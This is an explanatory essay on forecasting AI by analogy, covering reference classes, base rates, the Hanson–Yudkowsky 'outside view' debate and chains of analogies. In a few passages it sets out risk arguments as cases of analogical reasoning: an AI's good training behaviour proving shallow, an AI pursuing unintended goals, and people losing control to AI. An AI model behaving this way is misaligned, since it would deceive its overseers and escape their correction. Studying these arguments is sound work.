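# Forecasting AI by analogy, and how errors add up when analogies are chained

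## What it means to forecast AI by analogy

Forecasting by analogy means predicting what an unfamiliar thing will do from what a more familiar thing did. For example, a company may estimate a new product's sales from those of a similar older one. People who try to foresee the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on this method because no earlier society has left a record of building machines with such general abilities. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, electricity, the Industrial Revolution or the evolution of the human species. The forecasts they reach this way range from a slow rise in productivity to the end of human control.

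The bare argument takes three lines:

1. The source case had features F and outcome G.
2. AI has features F.
3. So AI will probably have outcome G.

The *source case* is the known case that the forecaster argues from, and the *target* is AI or the effect of AI at issue. For example, the source case could be nuclear weapons. They promised a decisive military advantage and rival states raced to build them (F), and the rivals ended up deterring one another (G). Advanced AI also promises a decisive advantage and rival states are racing to build it, so a forecaster could argue that they will probably end up deterring one another too. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed something close to this under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure and the threat might keep both from a bid for dominance. Hatz (2025) discusses the proposal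 in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case.

Anyone who argues this way should give a *mapping*, a list of which features of the source case correspond to which features of the target. Here the list might pair warheads with advanced AI systems, and enriched uranium with advanced computer chips. A *disanalogy* is a difference between the source case and the target that bears on the prediction. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than uranium. A developer can also release a finished AI model for anyone to copy, which has no counterpart in the nuclear case. (Hatz takes both points from Sastry and colleagues, who still favour controlling chips.) Many other differences don't affect the prediction. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations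 holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are similar. A data centre therefore doesn't need to look like a missile silo, but it matters a good deal whether the threat to destroy a data centre gives a government the same reason to hold back as in the nuclear case.

Many comparisons don't specify a mapping. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, call these "gestalt analogies" and give the printing press as an example. Someone who likens AI to the press might mean the scale on which it spreads text, the damage it does to established authorities on knowledge, or the speed of cultural change. Each reading has a different historical lesson. Until the speaker picks one, there is no F or G, and therefore no forecast to assess.

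The word "probably" in the third line also needs care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives nearly the same argument form and emphasizes that the premises never guarantee the conclusion. How strongly they support it varies widely. Engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because the equations for the two problems share a mathematical form. Thomas Reid had much weaker grounds in 1785 when he thought it "not unreasonable" that other planets have inhabitants because they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and, in several cases, have moons. The encyclopedia separates two meanings of "plausible", since a plausible claim may have a certain probability or may merely deserve investigation. Analogies about AI often show that a claim deserves investigation, but people then report the claim as though the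 analogy had given it a probability.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. A *reference class* is a set of past cases that the forecaster picks by a stated rule, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned the value of counting while working on a textbook. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked each member how much longer a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had not connected this with his own estimate, which was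 in line with everyone else's. The team took eight more years to finish the book.

The team's own estimates came from the *inside view*, or forecasting from the details of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written and the pace so far. Fox's second answer came from the *outside view*, or forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies, which is also the right claim to make for analogies about AI.

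This method is hard to apply to AI, though. Fox knew of quite a few curriculum teams, but the world has had only one nuclear revolution. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied early attempts at international control of the bomb, call this the n=1 problem, since one case gives no useful base rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, describes an analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer and less similar cases. He complains that people now say "outside view" when they extend a trend, defer to experts, or just feel that a claim sounds too strange, and he guesses that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class. These other methods may be good, but they lack the track record of reference classes, and calling them the "outside view" hides that.

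### Three uses of an analogy

Matthew Barnett, who criticizes most of the analogies in debates about AI risk, distinguishes three uses of analogies: to explain a new concept, to evoke a picture in the listener's head, or to supply a member of a reference class as a step towards a base rate or a model.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming for years and then tear off its keeper's face as an adult. The comparison is a good way to explain that good behaviour in training might not last. But it would be just as clear and vivid if every AI system stayed friendly for ever, so it isn't evidence that the danger is real. Evidence for a forecast is something we would expect to see more often if the forecast is true than if it is false. Only Barnett's third use of analogy offers such evidence, because the forecaster has to report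 how past cases turned out, and they could have turned out differently.

The distinction matters in practice because pictures influence people. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, from the Institute for Law & AI, cites a 2011 experiment on metaphors for crime. Participants who read of crime as a "beast" leaned towards law-and-order responses, while those who read of it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health-style measures, though a majority of both groups still favoured law and order. Neither word carried any information about what reduces crime. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The remark conveys how dangerous he thinks the sale is, but it gives no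 reason to expect one consequence of the sale over another.

A single case can sometimes be evidence if the likeness is close and specific. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect that researchers had seen only with morphine. The compound also resembled morphine in its chemical structure. He guessed that it might kill pain as well, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the case among its examples of analogical argument. Schaumann had a rare shared symptom and could test his guess in his own laboratory, but comparisons between AI and the Industrial Revolution have neither advantage.

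Barnett considers the third use weak until somebody has searched for all the relevant cases, not just those that fit the preferred image. He proposes arguing directly from how AI systems work instead. But his own expectation that AI will enter society gradually and under close supervision also relies on a likeness. By his account, it extends current trends, which assumes that the next few years will resemble the last few. This is a closer likeness than the chimpanzee analogy, but both involve intuitive judgements, and both can be improved by writing down the assumed likeness so that others can challenge it.

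Analogies are also useful for purposes other than forecasting. Hatz finds that writers often use nuclear history in ways that don't require a close resemblance to AI, such as to describe strategic rivalry, warn about policies that failed, or show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented data, but disclaims any suggestion that AI will follow the same path. A policymaker can learn from such a case without making a forecast, but it is a mistake to read the lesson as a prediction.

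### The comparisons in common use

Maas's review lists 55 analogies for AI. He sorts them by whether they concern what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process, a "stochastic parrot"), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk). He remarks that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That holds for metaphors used to frame a law, but a comparison used to make a forecast has to meet a stricter standard, because the forecast can be wrong.

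A few comparisons recur in forecasts. The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave a talk in 2017 called *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) draws on the Industrial Revolution, nuclear technology and the history of computing. Nate Soares, who works on the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, argues from evolution, in which natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants but produced humans who do not make that their aim. Geoffrey Hinton is among the researchers who modelled artificial neural networks on the brain. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, has likened building superior machines to inviting a superior alien species to be humanity's slaves. Hatz counts de Castris and Thomas (2024) among those who would borrow from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses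 climate science for governments, when designing institutions for AI.

| Source case | User | Prediction that people draw | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hendrycks and colleagues | Rival powers will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI | Governments can hardly see how far a rival's software has advanced |
| Electricity | Ng | AI will spread through every industry | Electric current has no goals and makes no decisions |
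| Industrial Revolution | Makrehchi | Long-run growth, with painful shocks to workers first | Engines replaced muscle; AI takes over mental work, perhaps much faster |
| Evolution | Soares | An AI's good conduct will prove shallow once its abilities leap ahead | Each person learns afresh from birth, so modern humans are not one trained system in a new setting |
| The brain | Hinton and his school | Larger networks will be more intelligent | Artificial networks learn by an algorithm that nobody has shown the brain to use |
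| Aliens or animals | Russell; Cotra | People may lose control of a mind unlike their own, however tame it seems | Developers train AI on human writing and can inspect and alter its parameters |
| Climate change | De Castris and Thomas | Managing AI will take global cooperation, and some states will leave the cost to others | Climate scientists agree on the cause of warming; AI researchers dispute the risk |

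The brain and climate rows report what a school of thought tends to expect, rather than one person's forecast. No row gives a date or a probability, which is typical of how people make these comparisons. The differences also vary in how much they matter. Electric current has no goals, which does little to weaken Ng's claim about industries but would ruin an attempt to infer from electrification that AI will stay under control. A disanalogy counts against a particular prediction, so a source case that fails for one question may still be useful for another.

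The comparisons people use for AI also change. Making Science Public (2025), a blog on the language of science, catalogued metaphors for AI in August 2024 and found that most conveyed wonder or usefulness, such as the oracle and the digital assistant. A little over a year later, its author judged that the metaphors had changed.

### Chains and parallel comparisons

Forecasts about AI seldom use one analogy alone. When there are several, it matters how they fit together.

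```
CHAIN
Evolution:              AI will acquire goals nobody intended
        ↓ so
Rival species:          AI will compete with people for resources
        ↓ so
Humans and chimpanzees: people will lose the competition

PARALLEL COMPARISONS
Nuclear treaties    →
Climate agreements  →   Will states agree to limit AI?
Aviation standards  →
```

In a *chain*, each step relies on the one before. If the comparison with evolution fails, and AI systems acquire just the goals their developers intended, the comparison with rival species no longer applies. The conclusion might still be true for some other reason, but this argument no longer supports it. *Compounding* is the growth of total error as a chain gains uncertain steps. It starts from the fact that several claims together can't be more probable than the least probable one alone.

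*Parallel comparisons* each bear on the same question separately. If a forecaster decides that nuclear treaties are a poor guide because inspectors can count missiles but not copies of a program, the climate and aviation cases still stand, and the forecaster can compare or average them. In a conversation excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman relays what he believes is the advice of Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in such forecasts, which is to pick more than one reference class, look at the statistics of each, and think harder if they disagree.

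Makrehchi's three source cases bear on separate questions, so they can't be averaged into one forecast. The nuclear case concerns rare catastrophes, the industrial case concerns work and growth, and the computing case concerns who controls the technology and who gets to use it. Even analogies that address the same question can share a hidden premise. Electricity, steam and the personal computer may all suggest gradual adoption, but in each case people operated a tool. Because they share this premise, the three give less support to the forecast than three independent analogies would, and all of them will mislead if AI systems come to act on their own account.

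A forecaster who wants to argue from such cases therefore has five jobs, and the order matters:

1. Choose the cases, by a rule fixed before looking at how they turned out.
2. Test the likeness, by asking whether the features that AI shares with a source case are the ones that produced the outcome there.
3. Derive a number from the cases that survive, with a range wide enough to admit how few they are.
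4. Count the dependent steps, and find out which of them would bring down the conclusion if it failed.
5. Check the forecast against events, which is possible only if the forecaster wrote down beforehand what would happen and by when.

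## Choosing the cases to compare AI with

In 1876 the logician John Venn considered the probability that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. An insurer could look up survival rates for Englishmen of fifty or for consumptives of fifty. Smith belongs to both groups, but his estimated chance of survival would be much higher based on the first. Venn observed that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. An event's probability can differ from class to class, and the frequencies within the classes don't determine which one to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this difficulty the *reference class problem*.

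Courts have also had to choose which cases to compare. In December 1991 officers at New York's JFK Airport arrested Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler from Nigeria. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, when nobody caught him. At one stage the prosecution offered figures for the drugs found on other Nigerian smugglers at JFK over the same period. But the comparison could have included smugglers of other nationalities or at other airports. Lawyers argued about the estimate through five cases.

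The philosopher James Franklin has proposed that the ideal class contains the cases that share every relevant feature with the one at hand, where a feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it. The price of a house varies with the number of bathrooms but not with the owner's eye colour, so a valuer should match houses on bathrooms. The valuer knows this from a large record of past sales. No such record exists for advanced AI, so forecasters have to use a theory of what causes what to decide which features are relevant, and those with different theories will pick different classes.

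### One question, three classes

Suppose the question is whether AI will kill at least a tenth of the people it reaches.

One candidate class is general-purpose technologies, which spread through most industries and prompt further inventions. The steam engine, electricity and the computer are standard examples. All three have contributed to accidents, and armies have used all three, but none has killed close to a tenth of the people it reached, so the base rate for deaths on that scale in this class is zero.

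The rate for weapons of mass destruction is also zero, but the class has only three members (chemical, biological and nuclear), and one large nuclear war would have made it one in three. The rate also depends on the death toll the forecaster asks about. If the question is whether AI will kill 50,000 people, at least two of the three weapons qualify, since gas killed roughly 100,000 people in the First World War and the atomic bombs of 1945 killed more. For general-purpose technologies, the rate at that lower threshold depends on whether the forecaster counts deaths in car crashes and air raids as caused by the engine.

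The third class is arrivals of a more capable species or society. The Americas after 1492 and Australia after 1788 both lost far more than a tenth of their people, and the Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe. Japan, which American warships forced open in the 1850s, suffered no similar loss. The rate of losses above a tenth is well over half, at least among the cases that come readily to mind.

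The answer therefore ranges from zero to more than half because forecasters disagree about what AI is, not about the historical facts. A forecaster who groups AI with the arrivals has already assumed that it will act on its own account, while one who groups it with electricity has assumed that it won't. The base rate can't be evidence for either assumption, because the forecaster used the assumption to choose the class.

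### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument over AI's reference class began in June 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson shared with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of machine superintelligence. They argued about the "singularity", a word Hanson used for any sudden jump to much faster growth and Yudkowsky used for an AI that rapidly improves itself.

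In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson complained that almost everyone who wrote on the subject imagined in detail how it might happen, forgetting how quickly errors accumulate in that kind of reasoning. He preferred to look at a class of similar events, and the class he chose was the rare occasions when growth had jumped to a faster pace with little warning. Yudkowsky set out the figures in a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010):

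| What grew | Beginning | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | about 15 times at first, 57 by now |

Hanson projected that the next economy would double every one to two weeks. The last column gives the past speed-ups, calculated from the doubling times. Dividing the present doubling time of fifteen years by these speed-ups gives anything from three weeks to a year, so such a projection is loose, and Hanson's shorter figure must depend on something more than this table.

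The class did have a rule, unlike most analogies for AI. One reader objected that multicellular life, sex, the first tools and writing had also changed the pace of things. Another answered that Hanson was using the best available data on growth, and those events are hard to see in it. It is reasonable for a rule to exclude some impressive candidates. Hanson was less sure about the oldest members. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an IEEE Spectrum article from the same year, he called the evidence for them very speculative, while suggesting that there may have been five eras in all, starting with the growth of the universe after the big bang. A strict reader might keep only two transitions, to farming and to industry.

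The forecast also depends on how far back the record goes. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether to rely on the very long run, in which growth accelerates, or on recent decades, in which it stagnates. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) grants that a reasonable inside view has world growth settling at 2.5 percent a year or less this century, as population growth slows and more countries catch up with the technological frontier. He then tests that expectation against an outside view, using a model of world output since 10,000 BCE or earlier. A record starting in 1970 would also provide an outside view, but it would contain no acceleration to extrapolate.

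Yudkowsky's first answer to Hanson, *The Outside View's Domain*, was a parable based on Plato's *Phaedo*. A speaker in the dialogue argues that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, and that since death is the opposite of life in the same way, the living must come from the dead. He concludes that "our souls exist in the house of Hades." He has put death into a class of similar cases and inferred that it follows the same pattern. Yudkowsky objected that two things alike in one respect need not be alike in another.

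Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works where psychologists have tested it. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had with previous essays. Yudkowsky compares such cases to balls drawn from one barrel, since roughly the same forces are at work each time and each old case is as similar to the new one as the old cases are to each other. Brains, farms and factories aren't alike in this way, so the experiments give no reason to trust a growth rate that Hanson derives from brains, farms and factories, let alone to ignore other arguments.

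His deeper objection was that a trend can't be assumed to continue once its cause changes. Human engineers, who all thought at about the same speed, produced Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, Yudkowsky was willing to predict that progress would speed up, but not by how much. He called this kind of loose, qualitative forecast from causes a "weak inside view". He named four differences that he thought would each break the analogy with past economies: an AI that can improve all of its own workings, thinking at the speed of transistors, molecular manufacturing, and minds that design other minds with chosen motives.

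Hanson thought that Yudkowsky had drawn the line between "surface" and "deep" likeness in the wrong place. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, from November 2008, he argues that likeness depends on the purpose of the comparison, and gives the example of a hammer and a mask. Comparing their texture and colour is superficial if someone wants to know how hard the hammer is to carry, but relevant if they want to hang it on a wall as art. To understand how people might create machine minds, Hanson relied on what economists know about innovation and growth, and by those measures humans, farming and industry were similar in the ways that mattered. He also disputed that self-improvement was new, since economies have always advanced partly by finding better ways to advance.

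By 2010 Yudkowsky was calling this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". A blogger called taw had classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw said had never come true. Hanson classed it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky preferred not to play, but said that if he had to, he would choose the origin of life and the change from evolution's designs to human ones, and would infer that anyone who expects business as usual will look foolish. Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterwards that it resembled the cases they chose and not the others.

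Yudkowsky was right that three or four transitions, so unlike each other, can't support a forecast in weeks. Hanson partly agreed. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. He also denied wanting to end the argument, and said that outside views deserved as much attention as inside views, but no more. But his original post had warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception, and Yudkowsky understandably took that as an attempt to discredit any reply in advance.

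Yudkowsky's alternative gives no dates, and one reader pointed out that a forecast without a date is very hard to refute, because its author can always say that the event hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky replied that he had no basis for giving numbers, which is fair, but it leaves the forecast just as hard to check. Hanson's best suggestion was to compare the concepts' track records. Economists had often used "innovation" and "growth" to analyse real events. Hanson asked who had used "self-improving intelligence" successfully, and what that concept leaves out.

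### Cases picked for their outcome

Yudkowsky thought people play reference class tennis because they search selectively for a class that supports a conclusion they already hold, then cry "outside view" to hide the search. His example was contact with aliens, for which Hanson thought the obvious class was past contacts between peoples. Yudkowsky asked why the class shouldn't be the trend in those same contacts, which he said had become more peaceful as technology advanced, so that very advanced aliens would be very peaceful.

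The selection of cases is probably the largest source of bias in forecasts by analogy. Readers can spot a poor likeness by examining the two cases, but they can't tell from the argument which other cases somebody considered and dropped.

Matthew Barnett asks why Cotra compares AI with a baby chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which people also raise and which rarely mauls anyone. He suspects that she passed over the retriever because it would have undermined her thesis, though he admits that it's hard to know. He asks the same question about the comparison with evolution, since training could also be compared with what a person learns within one lifetime.

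One reader defended the original podcast interview because the host, Rob Wiblin, had himself raised a rival picture, in which AI is a tool like Google Maps, and comparing several pictures is a good way to guard against bias. The reader also thought the chimpanzee was useful in a way that a retriever couldn't be. Many people assume that an AI will turn out well if its makers treat it as good parents treat a child, and the chimpanzee is a reminder that nature may outweigh nurture. Barnett answered that the tool comparison was a weak alternative, because few of the better-informed optimists think of AI that way. He agreed that appearances can be deceptive, but saw no strong evidence that they are in this case.

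Barnett has the stronger argument here. A rival analogy guards against bias only if people who hold the rival view would have chosen it. The two sides could instead have agreed on a reference class, such as animals that people raise from birth, and counted attacks on keepers. Dogs, cats, sheep and horses would make up nearly all of the class, and the rate of attacks would be tiny. Cotra could then argue that only undomesticated animals belong, because nobody has bred AI for tameness over thousands of years. Barnett could reply that developers select AI systems for good behaviour far more deliberately than any breeder selected dogs. They would then be arguing about how training works, which is the right subject. Another reader suggested, roughly, that a reference class is better the less controversial it is, and that the more easily people can answer it with a rival class, the closer it is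 to a mere analogy.

The economist James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* is a much larger collection. It lists thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong and pairs each with past cases in which a similar pattern did serious harm. Miller wants to show that worries about superintelligence extend existing patterns, so that nobody can dismiss them as fantasy. The catalogue succeeds, because one real case is enough to show that a kind of event is possible, and Miller has found cases across many fields.

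The essay can't show how often encounters between a stronger and a weaker party end in harm, because it includes only cases that did. Suppose history contains 1,000 such encounters. A diligent searcher could find 50 disasters if 5 percent ended in disaster for the weaker party, and 500 if 50 percent did. Fifty is enough to fill thirteen headings with vivid examples, so the essay could look the same in either case, and its length is very weak evidence of the rate.

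Some of Miller's claims go further than his method allows. In the section on takeover, he claims that a much smarter and better organized newcomer "typically" rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself, and that history "often" shows the stronger party dictating the future. To support these claims about frequency, he would have to include the weaker parties that held out, such as Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian army in 1896, and Siam, which no European power colonized. He has conceded in reply to a comment that including successful defences would have made the essay stronger.

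The same test applies to an argument often made by people who doubt the dangers of AI. They list earlier panics about technology that came to nothing, and infer that this one will too. The list leaves out any warning that was followed by harm. A complete list would include warnings that came true, such as those some public-health experts gave in the 1920s against putting lead in petrol. It would also include warnings of real dangers that people acted on. Scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase them out, and the worst scenarios never happened, so calling this case a panic would count a successful warning as a false alarm.

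Taw's class of failed prophecies has the same fault, and a second that more careful research can't fix. If a prophecy of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to add it to the list. Every surviving list of such prophecies must therefore show a success rate of zero, whether the danger was large or small. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, meaning that we can have the evidence only if somebody is there to observe it. The zero is still some evidence about smaller disasters, because those leave survivors to record them.

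### Is AI too different for any precedent?

Some people reject all these classes. They think a system more intelligent than any human would differ in kind from every earlier technology, so past base rates don't apply to it.

A critic of this position charges that no evidence could count against it. If someone points to history, its defenders say that no historical sample includes anything like superintelligence. If someone points to an obstacle, such as slow factories or cautious regulators, they say that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around it. And if today's AI systems turn out to be manageable, they say that the claim was never about today's systems. The critic thinks this is why people who know the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent and never converge. He adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists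 about how much the internet added to output. If experts can't explain the past, he argues, armchair deduction about an unprecedented machine should do even worse.

The first part of the charge is a fair criticism of many arguments about AI. But the part about historians also weakens the case for relying on precedent. If nobody knows why slavery ended, nobody knows which features of that case would have to recur for AI to follow the same course, so the precedent is no more reliable than the deduction.

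The best reply to the critic is that a clear mechanism can justify taking a case out of its class. One example is the question of whether AI will automate all mental work. A strict count of past technologies would give the answer no, since electricity, television and the internet didn't. But AI can already do parts of an accountant's job and keeps getting better at the rest. That is an obvious reason to expect it to do the whole job, and there was never a comparable reason with television. The reader who made this reply still thought past technologies were a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy. That seems right, because an exception has to be justified separately for each question, and this mechanism concerns only what AI can do. Firms still have to buy it, trust it and reorganize around it, as they did with electric motors.

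Knowing a mechanism also tends to show the direction of a change but not its size. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that chip designers already relied on computers, and needed more help from them with each generation just to keep Moore's law going, because the remaining problems kept getting harder. Faster minds would speed up progress and harder problems would slow it, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show what the net effect would be.

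Anyone who claims that AI is different should name the cause that produced the usual outcome in the class and explain why AI lacks or overrides it. They should also name something we would see fairly soon if the explanation were correct. Suppose somebody argues that AI will be adopted faster than new technologies usually are, because a company can copy a trained system in seconds, whereas training a person takes years. Then companies that have such systems should be expanding their use much faster than factories once installed electric motors. If they aren't, copying was not the bottleneck, and AI belongs in the class.

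### A procedure, with an invented example

A forecaster can make it much harder to choose cases because of their outcomes, though the choice will still involve judgement. The following example and its numbers are invented.

The first step is to define the question precisely enough that two people would score any past case the same way. "Will governments regulate AI?" is too vague, because almost everything is regulated a little. The forecaster in this example instead asks whether a national government will require developers to hold a licence within ten years of a technology's first commercial sale.

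The next step is to write down the inclusion rule before looking up any outcomes, and preferably to show it to somebody who expects a different answer. The rule should use only features that the forecaster can already observe in AI. "Technologies that caused a scandal" is a bad rule, since nobody yet knows which scandals AI will cause, and scandals help bring about licensing. Our forecaster chooses "new technologies sold to the public in one country between 1900 and 2000", and writes down two narrower rules that a critic might prefer.

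The forecaster then searches for every member of the class, preferably starting from a list compiled for another purpose, such as an encyclopedia of inventions, because its compiler had no stake in the question. Technologies that nobody thought of licensing matter most here, because they are easy to forget and leaving any out raises the rate. The forecaster finds 20 technologies.

| Inclusion rule | Members | Licensed within ten years | Base rate |
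|---|---|---|---|
| All new technologies sold to the public | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Only those whose failure can kill a bystander | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Only those that mainly process information | 8 | 1 | 13% |

AI fits all three rules. It processes information, and it can kill a bystander when it is driving a car. The forecaster can't settle the choice of rule by counting only the technologies that fit both of the narrower rules, which would be the most similar to AI, because in this example there are none. This happens often with AI, because each feature the forecaster adds makes the remaining cases more similar to AI but fewer, until none are left.

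The second row also shows why the forecaster has to set the rule before looking at the outcomes. One of the five dangerous technologies was not licensed. If the forecaster notices this and excludes it as "not really new", the rate rises from 80 to 100 percent. That reason might be true, but the forecaster would not have looked for it if the technology had been licensed like the others.

Finally, the forecaster should report results under at least two rival classes, including the one an opponent would choose. When the classes give similar rates, the choice between them matters little, and the forecast is more robust than one based on a single class. Here the rates range from 13 to 80 percent, so the forecast depends mainly on whether governments will treat AI as a dangerous machine or as a kind of publishing. The report should include all three rates, the rule behind each, and the full list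 of 20 technologies, so that readers can apply a different rule to the same cases.

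## Checking whether a likeness supports the prediction

A source case can share many features with AI and still not support a prediction about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

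### What makes an analogy a good one

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed sorting the features using terms from John Maynard Keynes. The *positive analogy* consists of the known similarities, and the *negative analogy* consists of the known differences. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. The feature a forecaster wants to predict starts out in the neutral analogy.

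Hesse discussed the argument that people live on the moon, since they live on Earth and the two bodies are alike. Both are solid and sunlit (the positive analogy), but the moon has no air (the negative analogy). Hesse required the shared features to be causally related to the outcome in the source case, here Earth. Sunlight does help people to live on Earth, so the argument meets this requirement. But she also thought an argument weak or invalid if a known difference tends to prevent the outcome. People can't live without air, so finding more similarities wouldn't make this argument sound.

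Requiring a causal link between the shared properties and the predicted one may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metal. Metal points attract laboratory electricity, so he guessed that they would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. But Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligent AI, so forecasters have more reason than he had to require a causal link.

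The psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of *structure mapping* says that people match the relations in two cases, favoring those that form a connected system, and then use the first case to fill in what is missing from the second. For example, doubling the pressure difference along a pipe doubles the flow of water, so someone who matches pressure with voltage will infer that doubling the voltage doubles the current in a wire.

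Her theory explains how people find analogies better than it explains whether they are sound, because a closer match does not always make a better argument. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more closely today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold is an obstacle to life, so the closer match makes life on Mars less plausible.

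Gentner also describes a study of which cases people remember. Researchers asked participants to argue a point about a scenario that paralleled a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70 percent of participants used the film in their argument when the scenario also looked like it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it didn't. Someone who compares AI with whatever comes to mind will probably miss cases that look different but work the same way.

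In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), Paul Bartha argues that a good analogy needs a clearly stated relationship that can be generalized. The forecaster has to explain what connects the known features to the outcome in the source case, and give some reason to think the same connection could exist in the target.

British courts have reasoned in much this way, asking whether the reason for an earlier ruling carries over to a new case. In 1932 the House of Lords found a maker of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker could foresee the harm, and the customer had no chance to inspect the drink. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. But the principle didn't protect a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about its defects. A lift is hardly more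 like a bottle of ginger beer than a crane is, so resemblance between the objects doesn't explain why the rulings differed.

John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general form can separate good analogies from bad ones. In an earlier paper he compares two inferences with identical wording. A chemist can infer the melting point of all bismuth from a few samples, but can't do the same for wax. The bismuth inference is safe because samples of a chemical element generally have the same melting point, whereas "wax" is a loose name for many substances.

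Norton (2011), in a draft chapter called *Analogy*, applies this view to Galileo. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light on the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, which grew until they joined it. Sunrise on Earth lights mountain peaks before the plains in the same way, so he inferred that the moon had mountains, some of them four miles high. Norton thinks the likeness to Earth contributed little to this inference. Galileo relied on the fact that straight rays of sunlight were casting shadows on the moon, and he could have made the same point with a person's head turning towards a lantern, where the tip of the nose lights up first. The moon also has depressions that look like seas, but they contain no water. The likeness to Earth is just as strong there, but no fact like the one about shadows supported an inference to water.

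Engineers test analogies by measurement. The *Reynolds analogy* compares how a gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls with how it loses heat to them. Its exact form is f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure, so the equation is very useful where it holds. Measurements showed that it fails for smooth flow and for liquids, and is only a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, which nobody could have learned by weighing the similarities between heat and momentum against the differences.

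Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that there is no universal formula for judging analogies, but still sees a role for general criteria. His position is more useful for AI, where the fact that would support an analogy is usually in dispute. Galileo knew how shadows form, but nobody understands nearly as well how training gives an AI system its motives. General criteria can at least help identify the missing fact.

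### Four questions to ask of any analogy

These ideas reduce to a short test:

1. What produced the outcome in the source case?
2. Is that cause present in AI?
3. Which known differences would block it?
4. What would we expect to see now if the likeness held?

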